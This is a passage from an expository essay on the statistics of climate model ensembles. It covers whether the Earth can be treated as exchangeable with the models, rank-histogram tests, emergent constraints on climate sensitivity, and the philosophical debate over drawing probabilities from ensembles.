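Once the precisions are fixed, the estimate of ν is the average of the Yᵢ weighted by λᵢ, and its variance is 1/(θ·Σλᵢ). With nine equally precise models, the variance is a ninth of that for a single model. The precisions are also unknown, which widens the final distribution somewhat. A model receives a high precision if its present temperature is close to the estimated truth and its future temperature is close to the consensus of the others. Tebaldi and colleagues took these two criteria, bias and convergence, from an earlier weighting scheme by Giorgi and Mearns. They acknowledged that rewarding agreement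 has a weakness, because one model might include a vital feedback that all the others omit.

A second version adds a regression across models:

Yᵢ = ν + β·(Xᵢ − μ) + error.

If a model has no bias in the present (Xᵢ = μ), its expected future value is exactly ν, so the true climate lies on the line. Sansom and colleagues confirm that when all the models are equally precise, the formula for the expected future climate is the same here as in an exchangeable regression.

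The assumption that models are scattered around the truth looked natural because every modelling group is trying to simulate the same planet, and nobody knows beforehand whether a given model will come out too warm or too cold. When several instruments measure one quantity, statisticians usually suppose that each reading equals the true value plus an independent error. Sansom and colleagues reject this picture for climate models but use a version of it for reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. The comparison with an instrument is easier to justify for a reanalysis because it approximates something that people observed.

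Tebaldi and colleagues also cited earlier CMIP comparisons, in which the ensemble mean had matched observations better than individual members did. They took this as implicit support for a distribution centred on the truth. The identity above removes most of that support, because the mean would have had a smaller error than the average member wherever the truth lay. Their remaining defence was that the assumption could be changed if reliable data on systematic biases became available, since an analyst could then correct the models' output for those biases.

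### How the models outvote the observation

For a given x*, the truth-centred reading changes only the width of the answer. But scientists know x* only through an imperfect observation, so the reading can also move the central estimate. If the models scatter around the true present climate, each of them is a further measurement of it. Sansom and colleagues found that, in estimating the present climate, the framework of Tebaldi and colleagues gives the models N times as much weight as exchangeability does, where N is the number of models (Sansom and colleagues write M).

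Let the models' present values have variance σₓ². On the truth-centred reading, the models supply N independent measurements of x*, with a combined precision of N/σₓ². On the exchangeable reading, even if we knew the centre perfectly, we would know only that the Earth lies within a typical distance σₓ of it. This is equivalent to a single measurement with precision 1/σₓ².

The choice between these readings can change the climate sensitivity estimated from Ψ. The standard errors that Williamson and Sansom report for the line imply that the sixteen models have an average Ψ of about 0.17 °C, with a standard deviation of about 0.056 °C. The observed value is 0.13 °C, with a standard error of 0.016 °C. On the truth-centred reading, the model average estimates the Earth's Ψ with a standard error of 0.056/√16, or 0.014 °C, so it is slightly more precise than the observed value. The combined estimate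 is 0.152 °C, which raises the climate sensitivity read off the line from 2.8 to 3.1 °C. On the exchangeable reading, the models get about 7% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.133 °C and the climate sensitivity stays at 2.8 °C.

With enough models of the same kind, a truth-centred analysis would give the ensemble consensus whatever the observation was, and its interval would shrink to nothing. Sansom and colleagues call the truth-centred assumption "unsupportable", given the errors that all climate models share. Annan and Hargreaves write that if it were true, modellers could predict the climate as precisely as they liked by building more models and averaging them, without better computers or a better understanding of the climate.

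### Attempts at repair

In *Bayesian Modeling of Uncertainty in Ensembles of Climate Models* (2009), Smith, Tebaldi and colleagues conceded that the earlier version sometimes gave "unrealistically low estimates of uncertainty", which they had come to regard as an artifact of the method. Their new version could treat the 22 regions together, using a model's performance in one region to help estimate its precision in the others. It could also include a bias for each model.

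They also added a cross-validation, which leaves out one climate model at a time, predicts it from the rest and checks whether the predictions have the right spread. This is a useful check on the description of the ensemble, but it cannot test the step that makes the truth-centred interval narrow. A left-out model has its own error under either interpretation, so the prediction for it includes the full scatter of the models, whereas the truth-centred distribution for the true climate leaves that scatter out. A truth-centred analysis can therefore predict every left-out model with the correct spread and still give an interval for the Earth's climate that is far too narrow.

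Tebaldi and Sansó (2009) went further towards the source of the problem and introduced an error common to all the models. In its simplest form the idea is

yᵢ = y* + d + eᵢ,

where d is the common bias. For the present climate, an analyst can estimate d by subtracting the observation from the average of the models. If the same d applies in the future, the analyst can subtract it from the models' future average too. This repairs a real fault. The models may now all be too warm together, and adding more of them no longer drags the estimate of the present climate away from the observation.

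However, Sansom and colleagues object that Tebaldi and Sansó treated the common bias as a fixed quantity to be estimated, which does not add to the uncertainty about the Earth as an unknown discrepancy would. In the simple version above, a large ensemble and a good observation determine d almost exactly, and the interval for the future climate becomes very narrow again. Suppose the models are on average 1 °C too warm in some region today and will be 2 °C too warm there at the end of the century. The correction removes only 1 °C, and the width of the interval does not account for the remaining error.

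Such a change is quite likely in some places. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of surface temperature, where a model's bias can depend heavily on whether snow covers the ground. Warming melts snow, so a correction estimated from today's snowy conditions may be wrong once the snow is gone.

For climate sensitivity, the common bias d cannot be estimated, because nobody has observed y* and the models determine only the sum y* + d. An analyst who wants to allow for a shared error has to decide, without using the ensemble, how large d might plausibly be.

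## Does the Earth look like one of its climate models?

Nobody has observed the Earth's climate sensitivity, but scientists have measured many other features of the climate that the models also simulate, and they can check where the Earth falls among the models on each one. The Earth should almost always fall near the middle if the models scatter around the truth. If it is instead exchangeable with the models, it should fall near the edge about as often as any single model does.

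### Counting ranks

Suppose four climate models put the average July temperature in one grid cell at 11, 12, 14 and 15 °C, and the observed average is 13 °C. The Earth's value is the third lowest of the five. A researcher can repeat this for every cell and count how often the Earth takes each rank. A bar chart of the counts is called a rank histogram, and weather forecasters routinely use it to check their ensembles.

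If the Earth is exchangeable with the four models, every rank is equally likely and the histogram should be flat. If the models are truth-centred, each is as likely to be too warm as too cold, so the Earth's rank has the same odds as the number of heads in four coin tosses, and the histogram should peak in the middle.

| Rank of the Earth among the five values | Exchangeable | Truth-centred |
|---|---|---|
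| Lowest | 20% | 6% |
| Second | 20% | 25% |
| Middle | 20% | 38% |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% |
| Highest | 20% | 6% |

The difference between the two readings grows quickly with the number of models. With sixteen models, the Earth would rank highest or lowest 12% of the time if it were exchangeable with them, but only about once in 33,000 cases on the truth-centred reading.

If the models are too much alike, the Earth often falls outside their range and the histogram is U-shaped. If they share a bias, the counts pile up at one end. A flat histogram isn't conclusive, because a dome shape in some regions and a U shape in others can add up to a flat total.

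### The present climate

In 2010, Annan and Hargreaves ranked the observed temperature, precipitation and air pressure within the ensemble from CMIP's third phase. The histograms of these ranks were nearly flat, with a slight dome. The observations fell near the middle somewhat more often than they would if the Earth were exchangeable with the models, but far less often than they would if the models were centred on the truth. If anything, the models were spread a little too widely.

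This is weaker evidence than thousands of separate tests would provide, because neighbouring grid cells on a map have similar errors. Annan and Hargreaves estimated that the differences among these models had only about 4.6 independent dimensions for temperature, 7.5 for precipitation and 3.4 for pressure. A temperature map is therefore equivalent to roughly five independent measurements. If sixteen models were so alike that the Earth lay outside their range 30% of the time instead of 12%, five such measurements would still all fall inside the range about one time in six.

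Modellers also tune their models, adjusting uncertain parameters until the simulated climate matches the present one reasonably well, so a good match is partly their own doing. Annan and Hargreaves therefore also cite a test on the Last Glacial Maximum, about 20,000 years ago, when ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The test compared simulated temperature changes with changes reconstructed from natural records, and the results were fairly consistent with the exchangeable reading there too. I find this more persuasive than the match to the present, because it concerns a change in climate and modellers had not tuned their models to it.

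Tuning may also explain why the answer depends on scale. Christiansen compared 45 models from CMIP's fifth phase with observed surface air temperatures from 1980 to 2005. For global yearly averages, the Earth lay close to the centre of the models, roughly as the truth-centred reading predicts. For monthly anomalies (departures from what is normal for the month) in single grid cells, the histogram was close to flat. *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* reports the same pattern in three other measures: the advantage of the ensemble mean over single models, the rate at which its error falls as models are added, and the correlation between the models' errors.

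Christiansen attributes this to modellers tuning mostly to large-scale features. Every group aims at the same observed global temperature and misses by a different small amount, so the results nearly fit the "truth plus independent error" description. But nobody tunes the temperature of a single grid cell in a particular month. Once tuning has given a model about the right average and amount of variation, its value for that month is like another draw from the distribution that produced the Earth's value.

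Although climate sensitivity describes the whole globe, the models may not be centred on its true value, because modellers can tune only to what someone has observed. *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) explains why past warming doesn't determine sensitivity either. Developers usually release a model only if it simulates twentieth-century warming realistically. A very sensitive model can do so if its aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have a strong enough cooling effect. So models can simulate similar past warming and still differ in how much they warm when carbon dioxide doubles.

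### Trends

Projections are about change, so observed trends are a more relevant test than average conditions. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2013) describe such a test for 1950 to 2011 in *Verification of regional model trends*. They measured how much each region had warmed relative to global warming, which removes differences in how fast the models warm overall. They then ranked the observed regional trend among the trends in the CMIP5 models.

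In a reliable ensemble, the observed trend should fall among the highest 5% of simulated trends on about 5% of the map, and among the lowest 5% on another 5%. For temperature, the actual shares were two to four times as large. Trends in yearly precipitation also fell in the tails too often. The temperature trends passed this test when van Oldenborgh and colleagues kept the differences in global warming between models, because those differences are large enough to make the range of simulated trends wide everywhere. The team concluded that the ensemble could not be used as a probability forecast of regional climate.

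Christiansen found exchangeability at the same small scales where the trends fail. Both results can hold because a monthly anomaly in one grid cell is mostly weather, so a model with realistic weather will pass that test even if it responds wrongly to greenhouse gases. A sixty-year trend averages out much of the weather and shows more of the response, which projections depend on. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan draw a similar distinction. They find broad predictions credible, such as faster warming over land than over the oceans, but see little evidence that fine-scale predictions are trustworthy.

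Van Oldenborgh and colleagues list two possible explanations for an unusual trend besides the models responding wrongly. The models may have too little slow natural variability, or modellers may have supplied the wrong inputs, such as too little air pollution over Europe in the winters of the 1950s. To separate these causes, *Exploiting large ensembles for a better yet simpler climate model evaluation* (Suarez-Gutierrez, Milinski and Maher, 2021) used ten climate models that had each been run many times. Runs of one model from different starting conditions differ only in their natural variability, so their average shows the response and their spread shows the variability.

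*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, a more recent review by Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), sorts 27 kinds of observed trend by how well models reproduce them. It lists ten successes, seven partial successes, six discrepancies and four uncertain cases. Global temperature and atmospheric moisture content are among the successes. In a typical partial success, the models reproduce the direction of the trend but not its size.

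The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate more warming in the east than in the west over recent decades, but in the real ocean the west has warmed more than the east. Simpson and colleagues compared the observed trend in the west–east temperature difference for 1979 to 2023 with 495 simulations. Only one simulation had a trend as large as the best observational estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest end of the observational uncertainty. A June 2026 article by CMIP still described the observed trends as lying at the very edge of the models' distribution or outside it, depending on the model.

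This may be weaker evidence against exchangeability than it seems. Simpson and colleagues warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who compares enough variables, regions and periods will find some by chance. If each of 27 independent comparisons had a 5% chance of failing by luck, we would expect one or two failures. There were six, but researchers have made far more than 27 comparisons, and some of the failures are probably connected, since the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean influence each other. Some earlier discrepancies have also disappeared. For example, the tropics once seemed to be widening much faster than in the models, until better data and a proper allowance for natural variability removed the difference.

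The regional result of van Oldenborgh and colleagues is less open to this objection because they counted nearly the whole map instead of picking out the worst places. Shaw and Kang (2026), in *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy*, report that discrepancies are accumulating as the planet warms, especially at regional scales.

### The planet's energy budget

One of the partial successes is directly relevant to climate sensitivity. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. Satellites have tracked it since 2001, and it has grown faster than in most models. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, split the trend up to 2023 into changes in absorbed sunlight and changes in emitted heat, and compared each with 37 models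 from CMIP's sixth phase.

The total trend had no clear relation to the models' climate sensitivity, but the trends in its two parts, absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat, did. Both have risen strongly on the real Earth but rise only weakly in the least sensitive models. No model with a climate sensitivity of 2.93 °C or less matched the satellite record. That range includes values around 2.8 °C, the central estimate from temperature variability (Ψ). Myhre and colleagues considered whether wrong aerosol inputs could explain the mismatch. For models with a sensitivity of 2.5 °C, the warming effect of declining aerosols would have to be at least 50% too weak.

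Myhre and colleagues also found that absorbed sunlight has risen more per degree of warming on the real Earth than in any of the 37 models, so on that measure the Earth is not typical of the models, even the more sensitive ones. The record is good evidence against the least sensitive models. It is weaker evidence for any particular higher sensitivity, because estimating one from the record relies on a relation among the models that may not hold for the Earth.

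### Two observed quantities at once

Most of these tests cover one quantity at a time, but an emergent constraint depends on a relation between two. In a few cases scientists have observed both quantities, so they can check whether the relation found in the models also holds for the Earth.

Simpson and colleagues plotted warming in the eastern tropical Pacific against global warming for 1979 to 2023. Models that warm more in the eastern Pacific also warm more globally. But all four observational datasets lie outside the cloud of model points, because the Earth has warmed more than the models' relation would suggest, given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed. A forecaster who knew only the Pacific trend and used this relation as an emergent constraint would have underestimated global warming. The models still count as successful on global warming alone, so the observed value of one variable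 can have a good rank among the models even when the models' relation between that variable and another fails for the Earth.

Arctic sea ice is a similar example. Models from CMIP's fifth phase could reproduce the observed ice loss only in simulations that warmed more than the real Earth did. Natural variability probably added to the real loss and may explain part of this mismatch. Researchers singled out both of these relations because something looked odd, and two such cases can't show how often the Earth departs from relations among models in general.

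### One model in place of the Earth

When y* is unknown, climate scientists often leave out one climate model at a time and treat it as the Earth, as Smith and colleagues did. In the regression on Ψ, the 66% intervals should contain the left-out model's climate sensitivity in ten or eleven of the sixteen cases.

This model-as-truth test can reveal a line that depends on one or two outliers, a relation that is curved, or intervals that are too narrow even when the truth is another model. It works less well if the ensemble contains near-duplicates, since the fit may then include a model very similar to the one standing in for the Earth. Leaving out all the models from that model's centre reduces the problem.

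But the test uses no measurements of the Earth, and the model that stands in for the Earth may omit the same processes as the models used to predict it. Passing the test shows only that the models are similar enough to predict one another.

A harder test is to predict systems of a different kind. Modellers can make a large ensemble from a single climate model by varying its uncertain parameters. Strong relations between observable quantities and climate sensitivity are easy to find in such an ensemble, because both depend on the same few parameters. Sanderson and colleagues describe a very large ensemble in which these relations were statistically robust but gave inaccurate predictions when a researcher applied them to the climate models in CMIP.

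Rank histograms had already shown that single-model ensembles can be much too narrow. Discussing his team's results, van Oldenborgh called such ensembles "hugely overconfident", even when they included many parameter settings. CMIP does better on the histograms. But the single-model relations were found to fail when they were tested in CMIP, a wider collection. As Sanderson and colleagues point out, there is no wider collection in which to test relations found in CMIP.

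### When every model lacks the same process

Sanderson and colleagues built a small artificial case to show how a shared omission can create a strong relation. Their simpler type of model is the single body from the theory behind Ψ, with its heating now written F. The other type adds a deep ocean with temperature T₀ and heat capacity C₀, which draws heat from the surface. Without a correction factor that they also include, its equations are

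C · dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T₀)
C₀ · dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

where λ is again the extra heat shed per degree of warming and γ measures how easily heat flows downwards. They made 50 versions of each type with different parameters. In every run the heating rose steadily for 140 years and then stayed constant for another 140, with some random variation throughout.

Warming at year 70 strongly predicted warming at year 280 among the models without a deep ocean, but it was a much worse predictor among the models with one. A version of Ψ also predicted warming at year 280 well in the models without a deep ocean, but had almost no correlation with it in the models with one.

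A rough calculation, which assumes that the surface adjusts quickly, shows why. The heating, F, is 3.5 watts per square metre at year 70 and 7 at the end. Without a deep ocean, warming is F/λ, so the final warming is twice the warming at year 70. With a deep ocean that is still cold, warming at year 70 is about F/(λ + γ). The final warming is again F/λ, but the surface reaches it only after the deep ocean has warmed, which takes centuries.

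| Type of model | λ | γ | Warming at year 70 | Final warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deep ocean | 2.0 | – | 1.75 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Deep ocean, weak uptake | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Deep ocean, strong uptake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 °C | 7.0 °C |

Someone who had only the simpler models would predict 3.5 °C for any planet that had warmed by 1.75 °C at year 70. The prediction would pass every model-as-truth test, and it would have a sound physical explanation, since λ does control the final warming. For a planet with a deep ocean, the prediction would always be much too low.

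Sanderson and colleagues argue that a strong correlation, which researchers usually count in favour of an emergent constraint, can also be a warning sign, because a tight relation is more likely when all the models use the same simple formula and differ only in its settings. In their example from CMIP, many models from the fifth phase calculate the decay of soil carbon with similar formulas based on temperature. A simple function of temperature and plant growth accounts for most of the differences in soil carbon between the models, but it doesn't reproduce the observed amounts. A well-known constraint on how tropical land carbon responds to warming may therefore amount to calibrating one shared formula.

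The danger is smaller when x and y are the same quantity at two times and the heating keeps rising in the same way. In the artificial case, warming at year 70 predicted warming at year 140 in both ensembles.

The constraint from atmospheric mixing by Sherwood and colleagues also looks better than the soil example in one respect, because the models in CMIP's fifth phase represent the lowest layer of the atmosphere in many different ways. But these models may not have covered the full range of behaviour in other clouds, such as those at middle levels. If so, mixing may account for most of the differences among the models but not most of the real uncertainty about the Earth. This might help explain why mixing and Ψ imply such different sensitivities. Temperature variability reflects all the feedbacks together, so the Ψ relation should depend less on whether modellers have sampled each one well,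 but it still did not hold up in CMIP's sixth phase.

Sanderson and colleagues admit that their argument can be repeated indefinitely, since one can always imagine a more complete model than the best available. The argument gives no estimate of the shared error's size or even its direction. So I think its persuasiveness depends on whether someone can name a specific process that the models lack or all treat alike, and explain how it would affect y at a given x. The deep ocean meets that standard in the artificial case, and soil decay comes close in CMIP.

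### The missing observation

The Earth's value of Ψ is reassuringly ordinary among the models. The observed value of 0.13 °C is about 0.7 standard deviations below the average of the sixteen models. But this comparison involves only x*. Conditional exchangeability is about the Earth's residual, which nobody can calculate without y*, its climate sensitivity. To observe that directly, scientists would have to hold carbon dioxide at twice its old level and wait centuries for the oceans to finish warming.

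Tests on other quantities can make it more or less plausible to treat the Earth as a typical model. Results from the tropical Pacific make it less plausible for relations that depend on the pattern of ocean warming, while those from the Last Glacial Maximum give it some support for large-scale temperature change. How far either result applies to the line between Ψ and climate sensitivity is a separate judgement, which can't be made by ranking x* among the models.

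## What could justify the judgement when the models are not a random sample?

Nobody can measure the Earth's residual from the line relating Ψ to climate sensitivity, so a scientist who applies that line to the Earth has to justify doing so by argument. Random sampling would be the simplest justification, but climate models are not drawn at random from a population, so the argument has to rest on something else.

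### Why an ensemble is not a sample

Each modelling group tries to represent the climate as well as it can, not to explore what the others might have got wrong. Katzav therefore concludes in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that the spread of an ensemble may be a poor guide to the real uncertainty. The spread measures how much the groups' best efforts differ, and all of them could be wrong by more than that.

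It is hard to see how anyone could do better by drawing models at random, because a random draw requires a probability for every model that could be drawn. Suppose a designer wants an ensemble that covers climate sensitivities from 1.5 to 6 °C. Spacing the models evenly in sensitivity puts two thirds of them above 3 °C. But sensitivity is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. The designer could also space the models evenly in λ, which would put only one third of them above 3 °C, and neither spacing is more natural. Katzav raises the same difficulty about the probabilities that climate scientists assign to sensitivity before looking at data.

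In *Ensembles vs. information theory*, Nearing and Gupta (2018) discuss ensembles of hydrological models, which represent rivers and their catchments. They know of no way to sample models so that the ensemble's spread relates reliably to uncertainty. They see an ensemble as a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the results change when the modelling choices change. A set of plausible models produces a range of plausible outcomes, but they write that this "is not a plausible range of outcomes", since reality may lie well outside it.

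The models might happen to be normally distributed around the truth, even though nobody drew them at random. But the philosopher Eric Winsberg has pointed out that nothing about how groups build models gives us a reason to expect this.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may share a flaw. Suppose sixteen models all predict that a region will become wetter. If each model independently had an 80% chance of being right, their agreement would be about four billion times as probable if the prediction was true as if it was false. But suppose that, if the prediction is false, there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw has given every model the same wrong answer. Their agreement is then at most 3.3 times as probable if the prediction is true, and someone who was initially 50% confident in the prediction should end up at most 77% confident. Adding a thousand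 models with the same possible flaw would not raise that limit.

The sampling objection applies less to an emergent constraint than to a simple count of models, because regression doesn't require a random sample of x. An agronomist who studies fertilizer chooses the doses and can still fit a good line through the yields. Similarly, having too many models with a high Ψ in the ensemble does little harm as long as the relation is linear. But the regression does need a representative set of responses at each value of x. If modelling groups tend to withhold versions with a surprising climate sensitivity, the residuals of the published models will be too small. The residual spread of 0.59 °C supplies most of the width of the interval for the Earth, so underestimating that spread would make the interval too narrow.

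### Whether inference needs a random draw

Statisticians disagree about what random sampling is for. On a design-based view, the sampling procedure itself justifies the inference. On a model-based view ("model" here means the statistical model), the procedure is useful because the statistician learns from it how the data relate to the target, and any other good source of that knowledge would do as well. In *When is an ensemble like a sample?*, the philosopher Corey Dethier defends the model-based view and applies it to climate ensembles.

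Dethier's main example is an experimenter who uses the swing of a pendulum to measure the radius of the Earth. Many small influences disturb each reading, and the experimenter can't calculate them all, so the analysis treats them as random errors. Although the readings aren't drawn from an existing population, the analysis is sound if it gives roughly the right likelihoods, meaning the probability of the readings for each possible value of the radius. Dethier argues that the approximations in climate models can be treated the same way. Nobody can trace how each one affects a model's result, but a statistical model can describe their combined effect. An unrepresentative ensemble makes the right statistical model harder to find, but it doesn't make the inference illegitimate.

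This answers the claim that statistics can *never* apply to an ensemble, but it doesn't justify any particular regression. A statistical model in which the Earth is conditionally exchangeable with the climate models fits the sixteen points exactly as well as one in which all the climate models share an error of 2 °C. On Dethier's view, the user has to justify choosing the first, and the fit can't provide that justification. A random draw would have justified the choice without further argument.

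Dethier's case study is the attribution of past warming, where scientists do have some means of checking the choice. They write the observed pattern of temperature change, Y, as

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + natural variability.

Each X is the pattern, or "fingerprint", that one cause, such as greenhouse gases, would produce alone, and each β measures how much that cause has contributed. The regression is run on the observed record of one planet, not across climate models. The models supply the fingerprints. The simplest method treats each fingerprint as exactly known. More elaborate methods use the ensemble to give each fingerprint a probability distribution, and Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, reports that these methods have been consistently more accurate and reliable.

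Before using such a distribution, scientists have to decide whether the true fingerprint is the centre of the models or one more draw. Comparisons of models with observations favoured one more draw, which supports the exchangeable reading. But those comparisons covered observed quantities, and Dethier accepts that the relation between models and truth may be different for the future climate. The exchangeable reading is therefore harder to justify for climate sensitivity.

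### Model choices as expressions of belief

Another defence treats the models as expressions of what their builders believe. Annan and Hargreaves describe the CMIP ensemble as sampling some of the uncertainty about parameterizations, and ask whether it in some way includes reality. If the models express their builders' beliefs, one can answer yes. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) explore a similar idea in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, where they consider ensembles as collections of expert judgements.

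Suppose that climate scientists are unsure how quickly clouds mix with the dry air around them. Their evidence supports a range of rates, some more probable than others. If each group picks a rate at random from that distribution, the models' rates are draws from the community's beliefs. According to those same beliefs, the true rate is also a draw from that distribution. If the same holds for every other choice that goes into a model, the Earth is exchangeable with the models in x and y together, which is more than the regression requires. The argument requires the groups to be honest about their uncertainty and to have neither too much nor too little of it, but it doesn't require a population of possible Earths.

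The weak point is that a group usually picks the value it thinks best, rather than picking at random from its beliefs. If all the groups had the same evidence and chose the most probable rate, their models would be identical, however unsure the groups were. In practice, the groups weigh the evidence differently, which produces some spread, but this spread need not match their uncertainty.

If the spread of the models were half as large as it should be and everything were normally distributed, the Earth would lie outside the range of sixteen models about 39% of the time, compared with 12% if it were exchangeable with them. In a regression, halving all the departures from the centre halves the residual spread but does not change the fitted line. The central estimate for the Earth would be unaffected, but the interval would be much too narrow.

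The nearly flat rank histograms for the present climate suggest that the spread is not generally this small, at least for quantities that modellers can compare with observations. Perhaps disagreement between groups offsets each group's caution. But the defence is now empirical, and it applies to climate sensitivity only by analogy.

Models also differ from what their builders believe. Limited computing power forces modellers to divide the atmosphere into boxes many kilometres wide, and a group may leave out a process it is sure exists because including it would take too much computation or because nobody knows how to simulate it well. So even if the choices within each formula accurately reflect modellers' uncertainty, the omissions do not, and they may be the same in every model.

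### Knowing which system is the Earth

Williamson and Sansom defend the regression as a summary of what a scientist knows, so the complexity of the real climate doesn't by itself refute it. A doctor can be equally unsure about two patients whose bodies differ in thousands of ways, as long as none of the known differences is relevant to the outcome.

This is a limited defence, because the indifference has to be genuine. Researchers typically decide that a relation applies to the Earth after seeing that it is strong among the models. One scientist told Williamson and Sansom by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate". Chance alone can produce such a correlation. When Williamson and Sansom used random numbers in place of 10,000 outputs from 43 models, the strongest correlation was usually between 0.7 and 0.85. They think that if a relation comes only from a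 search for strong correlations, it would be wrong to use the regression even with a low stated confidence.

The more serious difficulty is that climate scientists know something about the Earth's label. The Earth isn't a computer program with a grid, and it contains every process that modellers have left out. Rougier and colleagues rejected exchangeability with reality altogether, and Williamson and Sansom themselves argue against it as a general assumption.

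Scientists treat the models as exchangeable even though they know that one has a finer grid than another, or a different formula for rain. The models differ in many directions, and these differences tend to show up in the residuals, where the regression can measure them. The differences between the Earth and *all* the models don't show up there at all, so this practice doesn't by itself justify treating the Earth as exchangeable with the models.

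Like any missing process, these differences matter only if they affect y once x is known. We can partly check this by comparing the models. For example, if models with finer grids have higher residuals, the Earth, which has no grid, probably has a higher one still. If the residuals show no trend with grid size, that is mildly reassuring, though the models may all be too coarse for the effect to appear.

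In some cases scientists do know the direction of the effect. Katzav gives the example of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water northwards. Climate models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse in this century only if about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as in the best estimates for past collapses. The models appeared too stable. If none of them showed a collapse under realistic conditions, it would have been a mistake to infer that the real circulation was equally stable. Katzav concludes that the models' output and the truth do not come from the same sample here.

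The evidence is less direct for Ψ and climate sensitivity. Nobody has identified an omission that clearly raises or lowers sensitivity by a known amount at a given Ψ, but the result from atmospheric mixing and the satellite record of the Earth's energy budget both count against the lower part of the Ψ interval. Someone who knows about them is no longer indifferent to which member of that regression is the Earth.

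### Possibilities without probabilities

Some philosophers conclude that we should not derive probabilities from ensembles. On the possibilist view, a climate model shows that something could happen, and a set of models shows several things that could happen, but not how probable any of them is. Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav are the best-known defenders of this view.

Katzav's central argument is that turning a model's successes and failures into a probability is circular. It requires knowing how much they matter for the prediction. If a model simulates twentieth-century temperatures well and rainfall badly, for example, one has to know what that implies for its climate sensitivity. The main tool for working this out is a climate model, but the reliability of climate models is what is in doubt. Any probability might therefore be wrong by an amount that nobody can estimate.

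Katzav also argues that probabilities represent ignorance badly. A supervolcano eruption before 2100 has a low probability because such eruptions are known to be rare. The rapid collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might also receive a low probability, but because scientists don't yet know whether it could raise sea level substantially by then. Giving both events the same small number would hide this difference.

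Possibility theory offers a formal alternative. It assigns each proposition a value between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and several rival propositions can all have the value 1. The possibility that at least one of two propositions is true is the larger of their two values,

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)),

whereas the probabilities of two exclusive propositions would add up. If one climate model establishes that a sensitivity of 3 °C is fully possible, its value is 1, and fifteen more models that agree leave it at 1. Agreement can't inflate anyone's confidence.

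Dethier objects that possibilism discards some of what scientists know. A bare list of possibilities understates their knowledge, while a probability distribution may overstate it, and which error is worse depends on the case. If models give no information about the actual world, the standard attribution studies can't show that people caused most of the observed warming, only that they may have. Dethier also points to models from as far back as the 1970s that predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature well. Someone who had no view about that relation should have shifted their beliefs towards the models' results.

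Rare outcomes pose another problem for possibilists. An outcome with a probability of 5% has only an even chance of appearing at least once in fourteen random draws. A set of a few dozen models that differ too little from one another may never show it, whereas a fitted probability distribution at least has tails, which give some probability to outcomes that no model shows. Dethier accepts that scientists might give policymakers only coarse statements, but argues that they should coarsen their results at the last step, as one rounds a number at the end of a calculation.

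Katzav replies that possibilists can also use evidence from outside the ensemble to describe extremes, and that a tail fitted to models with a shared flaw may be misleading. He adds that his argument rested on the lack of any reliable way to work out what the models' errors imply, not on the mere fact that models are idealized.

Katzav's charge of circularity fails for the quantity that the old temperature forecasts predicted, because the later observations didn't come from a climate model. It would be odd to treat such a record as evidence only of what is possible. No comparable record exists for climate sensitivity read off from Ψ, so the charge is much harder to answer in that case.

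The IPCC has sometimes taken a middle course. Its fifth assessment report took ranges that covered the central 90% of the model results and called them only "likely" (at least 66%). With a normal distribution, lowering the probability of a range from 90% to exactly 66% is equivalent to making the standard deviation about 1.7 times as large. Under the same rule, the Ψ regression's 90% interval of about 1.7 to 3.9 °C would be called only "likely". Katzav considers the IPCC's approach an improvement, but objects that it still treats agreement between models as a sign of probability and gives no information about what lies outside the range.

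### What a user of the regression can report

These positions lead to different statements about the Earth, even when everyone accepts the same sixteen model points and the same measurement of Ψ.

| Position | What its holder can report about climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Only a random draw justifies a probability | The line and the scatter of the sixteen climate models, with no interval for the Earth |
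| A well-supported statistical model is enough | A 66% interval of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, if there is separate evidence that the Earth's residual is like a model's |
| Modellers' choices express beliefs of the right width | The same interval, as the opinion implied by those choices |
| Knowing which system is the Earth makes no difference | The same interval, as the scientist's own belief given Ψ |
| Knowing which system is the Earth does make a difference | A wider or shifted interval, with an argument for the change |
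| Models show only possibilities | That values around 2.8 °C are possible, if they fit background knowledge, with no probability for them or for higher values |

This matters most in practice for high sensitivities. The standard calculation gives values above 4.5 °C a probability of less than half a percent. A possibilist would reject that number, but people who accept the 66% interval should also be wary of it. Sixteen residuals contain almost no information about events rarer than one in two hundred, so the figure comes mostly from assuming that residuals follow a normal curve far beyond the range of existing models.

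## How can the assumption be weakened without giving up the regression?

Climate scientists can keep the fitted line without assuming that the Earth behaves like one more climate model. Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013) do this in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles* by treating a group of climate models as exchangeable with one another and assuming that the Earth relates to each of them in the same way without being one of them. They call such an Earth "coexchangeable" with the models.

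### A representative model and a discrepancy

Rougier and colleagues start by choosing a subset of models, because a full CMIP ensemble contains closely related models that are hard to treat as exchangeable. Even for the subset, they need only a weaker judgement called second-order exchangeability. According to *Definition of Term*, in the documentation of the statistics package mogp-emulator, this means that every member has the same mean and variance, and every pair has the same covariance (a measure of how much two quantities vary together). The distributions can otherwise differ.

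Anyone who makes this judgement can write the value for climate model i as

yᵢ = M + Rᵢ.

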